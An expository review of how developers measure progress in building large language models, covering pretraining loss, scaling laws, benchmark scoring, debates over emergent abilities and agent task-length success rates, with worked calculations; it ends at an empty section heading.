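# Leading indicators and task success as measures of progress in frontier AI development

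## What developers measure while a model is being built

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend weeks or months building one, and they need to measure progress long before the model is usable. They therefore use proxy metrics, which stand in for the outcome they want but cost less to measure, change more smoothly or are available sooner. That outcome is task success, the share of attempts at a defined task that end in a correct or accepted result. A leading indicator is a proxy metric that changes before task success does and has a stable enough relation to it to support a forecast. The best-known candidate is pretraining loss.

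### Pretraining loss by hand

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To compute the loss, a developer takes text that the model has not seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural log of each probability and averages the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, seeing only what comes before, gives the words these (invented) probabilities:

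| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.21, and dividing by four gives the loss, 2.30. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 10 here. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

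If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.20 and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss drops to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. Loss falls as models improve, so a graph of progress slopes downward. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses "perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" interchangeably, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

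A loss figure means little without knowing which text it was measured on and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) was used. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions over the same text, so the same total uncertainty gives a higher average loss per token. One remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. The choice of text still affects the result, because code is easier to predict than poetry.

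### From trial run to release

Most leading companies keep their training logs private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

Developers begin with small trial runs. To choose the mix of training text, the Olmo team trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and used the results to predict which mix would work best. Ordinary test scores are nearly useless at that size because small models perform at chance level on maths, code and multiple-choice questions. The team instead measured correct-answer likelihood, the probability a model gives to the right answer whether or not it would choose that answer, which gave a usable signal even for small models. Their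 version is the negative log of that probability per byte of the answer, so lower is better.

Developers then begin pretraining itself, during which they can measure loss almost continuously. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and can run tests on them. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, including two short closing stages. One of these was midtraining, which used higher-quality text and worked problems.

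Post-training follows pretraining. The Olmo team fine-tuned the model on worked examples, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This took about nine days in total. The team ran most steps several times because the theory of post-training is less developed. Pretraining loss no longer measures progress at this stage, so developers track rewards and test scores. Microsoft AI (2026), for instance, plots the test performance of its MAI-Thinking-1 model over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

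A company's staff often use a model before the public does, which gives the developer its first chance to measure success in real work, such as by counting how many of the model's code changes reviewers accept. Outside users provide far more of this evidence after release, but that is too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### The power law and its conditions

Developers trust pretraining loss because they can forecast it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported results from models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a power law in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. When the model was the best size for the available compute, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89. The paper noted that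 the trend had to flatten eventually, because no model can reach a loss of zero on real text, where the next word is often uncertain.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training, and both shrink as the developer spends more.

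The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their theory, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, so the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. With ten times the compute, and N and D increased by the same factor, the predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

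A tenfold increase in cost lowers the loss by 0.05, which is less than 3% of the total but about a third of the loss that could be removed. The formula alone can't be used to work out how much that fall improves the model's abilities.

The law holds for a fixed training recipe, meaning the same network design, kind of data and training procedure. The two founding papers gave different advice on how to use a tenfold increase in computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times more text, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings that these laws hold only while the composition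 of the pretraining data stays the same.

A better recipe shifts the whole curve, so a developer reaches the same loss with less compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic's account of its own methods, compares recipes this way, using their loss on unseen code.

Even with the training recipe fixed, predictions can get worse as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large ones grows. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on its original data and found this pattern. However, König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They add that small runs alone cannot establish whether a scaling law will extend to a larger scale, so developers have to train the larger model to find out.

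### From loss to useful work

Nobody buys a model for its loss. Developers test abilities with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic checks, and three ways of scoring them recur:

- **Accuracy** is the share of items answered correctly. On multiple-choice tests the scorer often just checks whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so zero is not the floor.
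- **Exact match** is the share of items on which the model's written answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after some tidying of the format. An almost correct number scores nothing.
- **Pass@k**, common for code, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65%.

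The choice of score can change how capable a model looks by a good deal, as the pass@k figures suggest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses all three kinds of score across twelve benchmarks and rescales multiple-choice accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, 40% accuracy then becomes 20%.

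Between the money a developer spends and the work a customer gets done there is a chain:

compute → pretraining loss → correct-answer likelihood → benchmark score → success in real work

Each link is approximate. The power law relates compute to loss under the conditions above. The link between loss and correct-answer likelihood is less reliable, because loss averages over every token in a large body of text, and performance on a chemistry exam depends on very few of them.

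A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found that larger models give higher probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. Accuracy improves only as the correct option gains probability relative to the incorrect ones. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and an incorrect one 0.35 gets no credit for the question, but it gets full credit if the correct option rises to 0.36. This is one way emergence can arise, the pattern in which task success stays at chance level and then rises quickly.

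The last link, between benchmark results and performance in real jobs, is probably the weakest, because benchmark problems tend to be short and self-contained, with answers that a program can check. Most jobs are very different.

### What makes an indicator lead

A proxy metric must meet three conditions to be a leading indicator. It must change earlier than task success does. Its relation to task success must be stable, so that a given change in the proxy keeps meaning roughly the same thing. And it must take fewer resources to measure than task success, or be less noisy, since otherwise a developer could just measure task success directly.

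An indicator that passes one of these tests may fail another. Running a model through a large benchmark is expensive, so some researchers run a small sample of the items and estimate the full score from that. This is cheaper, but König and colleagues report that such approximations fail for the best-performing models, which are the ones a leading developer most wants to assess. The method therefore fails the stability test. It also gives no earlier signal than the full benchmark, because both need the same trained model.

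Developers may also drop a measure because it is too noisy. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from their development suite because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

Pretraining loss is available early. In the Olmo project, producing a tested reasoning model took about 56 days, and the loss could be measured from the start. It is also inexpensive to measure because no one has to write or mark questions. Its stability is harder to judge because it depends on what kind of progress the developer has in mind.

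### Progress across sizes, within a run and over time

People use "progress" for three different comparisons, and a graph of falling loss can show any of them.

Developers can compare finished models of different sizes trained on the same recipe, or compare one model at different points in its training run, such as day 10 and day 30. Xia and colleagues did both, using checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity strongly predicted performance regardless of model size, so a large model early in training did about as well as a smaller one that reached the same perplexity later in its own run. This is good evidence that the relationship between perplexity and task performance is stable within one model family and one recipe.

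*How2Everything* (2026) scores models on how-to procedures gathered from the web and reports results for an earlier generation of Olmo models. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.09 early in pretraining and 10.43 at the end, while the model with 1 billion parameters finished pretraining at 1.59. Midtraining, a change of recipe late in the process, then more than doubled the larger model's score to 22.29.

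A checkpoint's loss partway through a training run can be a misleading estimate of what a shorter run would achieve. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a partway checkpoint therefore has a higher loss than a model whose run was planned to end at that point. They believe this led Kaplan and colleagues to undervalue short runs and so recommend models that were too large for their data.

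The third comparison is between models released in different years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), for example, examines OpenAI's published losses by release date. The recipe changes between these models along with everything else, which makes pretraining loss a less stable indicator of ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines how reasoning models with public parameters improved over time if the loss of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. Their scores on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as the trend among the best such models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). The same loss went with greater ability in later years, mainly, it seems, because post-training had improved.

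Benchmark scores are also hard to compare across years. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given score, but König and colleagues warn that better network designs may not explain all of this gain, because training data changed over the same years and developers increasingly tuned it to resemble the benchmarks.

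## How steady improvement turns into a sudden jump in a score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have wrongly suggested that the larger models could not do this arithmetic either.

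The size at which scores on a task begin to climb can differ from one model family to another. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion both scored near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and network design as possible reasons.

A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had explained why this pattern matters for safety. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model 80%, although loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting loss and predicting a specific ability to predicting weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Because loss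 falls smoothly, a company can be confident enough to pay for a larger model, but it can't tell from the loss which abilities that model will have. A harmful ability could be absent from every small model that a safety team tests, and the company might release the large one without knowing to look for it.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Their argument goes like this:

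1. Within one model family, the loss per token on the task falls smoothly as the models grow. They use a power law as an illustration, but any smooth fall will do.
2. The probability p that a model produces the correct token equals e raised to the power of minus the loss, so p rises smoothly too.
3. The test gives a point only if every token of the answer is correct. If errors are independent, an answer of L tokens succeeds with probability p^L.
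4. Researchers plot the score against model size on a logarithmic scale. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.
5. A small test records that long stretch as exactly zero, and a family with few large models leaves the climb almost without data points.

At no point in this story does a model change suddenly.

Premise 1 needs more support than the scaling laws provide. Those laws describe average loss, which can fall smoothly even when loss on the few tokens that a task depends on changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues used the weather to make this point. Researchers therefore have to check the premise for each task.

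Premise 2 holds when the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Many tests instead take the most probable token, so the result depends only on whether the right token ranks first. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) covers this case. It starts from a smooth law for how often the right token ranks among the model's top few choices and derives the same S-shaped climb, again assuming independence.

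The arithmetic of premise 3 does most of the work. L can count the tokens in an answer or the steps in a longer job:

| Success per step (p) | Loss per step | Expected errors in 10 steps | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
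| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

When p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the success rate on the 10-step task goes from 60% to 90%, and the success rate on the 100-step task increases about sixtyfold. For longer tasks, the success rate starts to rise at a higher p, and the rise happens over a narrower range of p. But the expected number of errors is L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error rate, without a sudden drop.

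*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to solve for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When per-step accuracy is already high, an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish.

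A pass mark has a similar effect even when a task has only one step. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, describes an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps increases gradually with training, but the share that clear the hurdle rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form as a continuous score and a benchmark that reports only how often the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 3. As the average climbs from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and then 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy also has such a threshold.

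### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on arithmetic, the best-known case. They had four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers as right or wrong, the usual jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, the models improved smoothly with size.

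They also generated many more test problems, which revealed that even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This is good evidence that the account holds for arithmetic, although four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, with no data in between.

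Their next test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under every reasonable metric. To find jumps, they divided the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, which gives a high value when one large leap occurs among small steps. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. A list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand included only 4 of the 39, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

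That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear there whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues' follow-up is more convincing. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right outcome.

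"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look emergent by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. A scoring rule can therefore create a jump by itself,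 but determining whether it created a particular jump in a language model takes a rescoring like the one for LaMDA.

The paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities, and claims only that some earlier reports of them look like artefacts of the analysis. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergent abilities. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong.

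Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the answers improved among small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a pass mark can produce a jump in a single step. It is harder to answer Wei and colleagues' other objection, that knowing the loss was improving did not let them predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

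### Success rates too low for a small test

Suppose that a model attempts n problems and solves none. Its true success rate q might still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n, so the largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After zero successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural log of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.3% after 1,000.

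A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. A better model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds about six times as often. On a test of 100 such tasks, the weaker model would score zero 91% of the time and the better one 55% of the time, so a developer could easily see no difference between them.

For a dangerous ability, the difference between a success rate of zero and one near zero can matter a great deal. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, a user who tries a thousand times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

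Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with low success rates by writing more problems. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead had the model make more attempts at each problem. Their method, PassUntil, draws answers from the model at random and checks each one, stopping once r have passed. The score is r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped at around 100,000 attempts even if too few had passed, so they could measure success rates near one in 100,000.

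The score is a maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable. On average, it overestimates the true rate when r is small. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and r = 1, the scores from many repetitions average about seven in 1,000. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove this bias, but this formula requires at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data. They used the models with 0.03 billion to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how a 2.4-billion-parameter model would do, fitting a separate curve to each problem:

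| Task | Model series | Forecast success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 1 | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The best forecast, which the paper's abstract reports, had an error of 0.05% on HumanEval. The worst, on Emoji Movie, was 19% too high, but it is still impressive because researchers often cite that task as an example of emergence. At a success rate of 0.26%, an ordinary test with one attempt at each of 100 questions would give a score of zero about three times in four. However, the forecasts were for a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make them.

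PassUntil needs a quick automatic check, because at a success rate of one in 100,000, each success takes 100,000 attempts on average. It also does not suit multiple-choice tests, because random guessing soon produces the right answer.

### Dependent errors and self-correction

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in successive tokens are not really independent. This can push success above or below p^L.

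When problems vary in difficulty, the success rate is higher than the formula predicts from average step accuracy. If a model gets every step right on half of a set of ten-step problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 90%, for which the formula (0.9^10) predicts 35% success. The actual success rate is 55%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder problems.

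Something similar seems to happen in longer tasks. The research nonprofit METR gives AI agents (models that act over many steps, usually with tools) tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success is then p^L, with L counted in minutes instead of steps. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

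Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the ratio is between a quarter and a sixth. Ord now thinks that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some are harder than others. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy, and the average failure rate appears to fall even though no task gets easier as it goes on. With the kind of curve METR fits, a ratio of a quarter or less is compatible with either a constant or a rising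 failure rate within every task. Zhao also cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

Researchers can use controlled experiments to study the individual steps of a task, and they have found effects that lower the success rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. A model that stayed 99% accurate at each step would have a 50% chance of reaching step 69 without an error. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

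To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Even with a flawless record, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. Earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Length may still lower it, because Zhao found in four experiments on two open reasoning models that asking for twice as many steps reduced accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. So p depends on L, and a developer can't predict success on long tasks by measuring p on short ones and raising it to a higher power.

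Models can also correct their own errors, whereas the formula assumes that any error is fatal. For a 100-step task with p = 0.95, the formula gives a success rate of 0.6%. If the model learns to catch and repair four out of five of its errors, its effective step accuracy rises to 0.99 and its success rate to 37%, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time. Correct-answer likelihood would miss most of this gain because it doesn't measure recovery from errors. Such gains may occur in practice. When METR's researchers compared failed runs of a GPT-4 model with failed runs of a newer model, they found the newer one much better at adapting to its mistakes.

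### When only a complete answer is useful

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 is a better answer than −9.34. Partial credit is reasonable for tracking learning, but someone who needs the exact sum would reject both answers. Wei similarly replies to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues agree that a smooth substitute gives too little information about the score people care about, so they kept the strict score and measured it more finely.

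This seems right, so a jump caused by the metric can still be a real jump in usefulness. A program that makes 100 changes to a company's accounts and gets one wrong may be worse than no program. For its owner, the tool starts to work when the score rises from 0.6% to 90% in the last column of the first table, however gradually p changes.

The success rate at which a model's usefulness jumps depends on how much work it takes to check its answers. If an automatic test can reject bad answers, a model that succeeds one time in ten is already valuable, because the user can run it again. If a person has to check every result, a 90% success rate may not be enough.

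The metric explanation helps forecasters less than one might hope. If they can only narrow p to between 0.985 and 0.995, their forecast for a 100-step task runs from 22% to 61%. Barak adds that nobody knows how to divide many real tasks into predictable steps until a model has solved them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable, since Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell when a metric will improve abruptly.

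### Growth that a chain of steps does not explain

PassUntil also gave Hu and colleagues a way to check whether p^L can account for the shape of the climb. If loss on the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N, task success should follow

$$q(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where c and α are constants for the task. Plotting log(−log q) against log N then gives a straight line, and a steeper line means faster improvement.

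If a task has several steps, each following this law at its own speed, larger models soon master the steps that improve quickly, and the slowest step becomes the bottleneck. Hu and colleagues prove that the line must therefore flatten or stay straight as models grow.

The success curve got steeper on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks built around unusual patterns. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models had no successes to plot. The evidence is modest because each task had only 20 questions, but it doesn't fit a chain of smoothly improving steps. Either success on the individual steps was accelerating, or something else caused the steepening.

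Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits, or groups of components, that each solve the task differently, and that a better circuit takes over as models grow. Their curves fit this idea, though they call their own test of it superficial. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also points to changes inside the model, because it reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, which a pass mark or chain of steps cannot explain.

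## When the model itself changes suddenly

If a jump remains when a large test is scored with a continuous measure, the scoring rule cannot explain it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for such jumps by plotting task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

### A loss threshold near 2.2

They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. Every model had the same network design, tokenizer and mix of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The three main models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the team tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, none larger than 6 billion parameters, completed training runs of 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

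On all 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. Compute predicted scores less well, since on most tasks the curve of score against compute was different for each model size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four were harder: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

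The threshold on MMLU, at least, is hard to explain as an effect of measurement. The test has 14,042 questions, so a model that guesses among four options should score within about 0.7 percentage points of 25%, and even a small early gain would have been visible. Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, correct-answer likelihood and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. They did not rescore the two maths benchmarks, which require several steps of working and an exact final answer, so the choice of metric might still explain the flat stretch on those.

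Du and colleagues' analysis of the Brier score also weakens some of Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence. In their version, the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, and lower is better. Suppose a test has four options that are equally often correct. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither can tell which answer is right, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 doesn't show any gain in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's tasks, the jumps became smooth improvement, but Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. They had to assume how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores, so their objection is plausible but unproven.

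If an ability depends on a loss threshold, the model size at which it appears depends on the amount of training text. Take the corrected Hoffmann formula and suppose that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2. (This is only an illustration, since the two teams measured loss on different text.) The smallest model that reaches the threshold has

$$N^* = \left(\frac{A}{2.2 - E - B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

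parameters. That is about 1.5 billion with 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and about 2.8 billion with 300 billion tokens.

Developers could not have predicted the loss threshold of 2.2 from models that had not yet reached it, because those models scored at chance and nothing in their loss indicated that a change was near. Once one model has crossed a threshold, a developer can predict when others trained with the same recipe will cross it. But a loss of 2.2 is not comparable between models that use different tokenizers or training data.

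Du and colleagues also checked two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia. The results for both supported the link between loss and scores but could not be used to confirm the threshold, because the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers did not release the checkpoints. So the evidence for the threshold comes from one team's models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

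### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of how total loss can fall smoothly while abilities arrive suddenly. They make three assumptions:

1. What a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it.
2. Models learn the skills in order of usefulness, starting with the one that reduces loss the most.
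3. Usefulness follows a power law. The k-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

The arithmetic is easiest when α = 1. In suitable units, learning skill k then lowers the loss by 1/k². After a model has learned n skills, the loss that it could still remove is

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2} \approx \int_n^{\infty}\frac{dx}{x^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

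So the remaining loss follows a power law, although every skill arrived all at once. Now suppose that a benchmark tests only skill 50:

| Skills learned | Loss still removable | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0% |
| 49 | 0.0202 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.0198 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 100% |

Learning skill 50 lowers the loss by 0.0004, which is 2% of what was left. Skills 49 and 51 lower it by almost the same amount, so the loss curve doesn't show which of these drops matters for the benchmark. If a benchmark instead requires many skills from different places in the order, its score rises gradually.

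To connect this to scale, Michaud and colleagues suppose that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times the size can hold ten times as many skills. They also suppose that each skill takes the same number of examples to learn. With α = 1, the number of examples of skill k is proportional to 1/k², so a model needs 100 times as much text to learn ten times as many skills.

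For Pythia, a family of open models, the measured α is about 0.083. With an α this small, the value of successive skills falls far more slowly than in the table, and a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the removable loss.

The first test of the idea used an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Total loss fell along a power law, while loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when the data has the right structure.

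It is less clear whether ordinary text has that structure. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, loss dropped at one model size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which under the theory is because predicting those tokens takes several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps will fit any smooth curve. The researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they used only one training run per size.

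The team also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to use the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. According to the theory, group sizes should fall with rank along a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The team measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory, but also with quite different ones. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the model, suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

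Unlike a loss threshold, this theory could in principle forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. A developer would estimate how often the ability helps to predict the training text, which gives its place in the order. Michaud and colleagues suggested this but did not try it on a language model. It would probably be difficult for the abilities that worry safety teams, such as planning a cyberattack, since it's not obvious how to count the sentences that such an ability makes easier to predict.

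### Progress during a plateau

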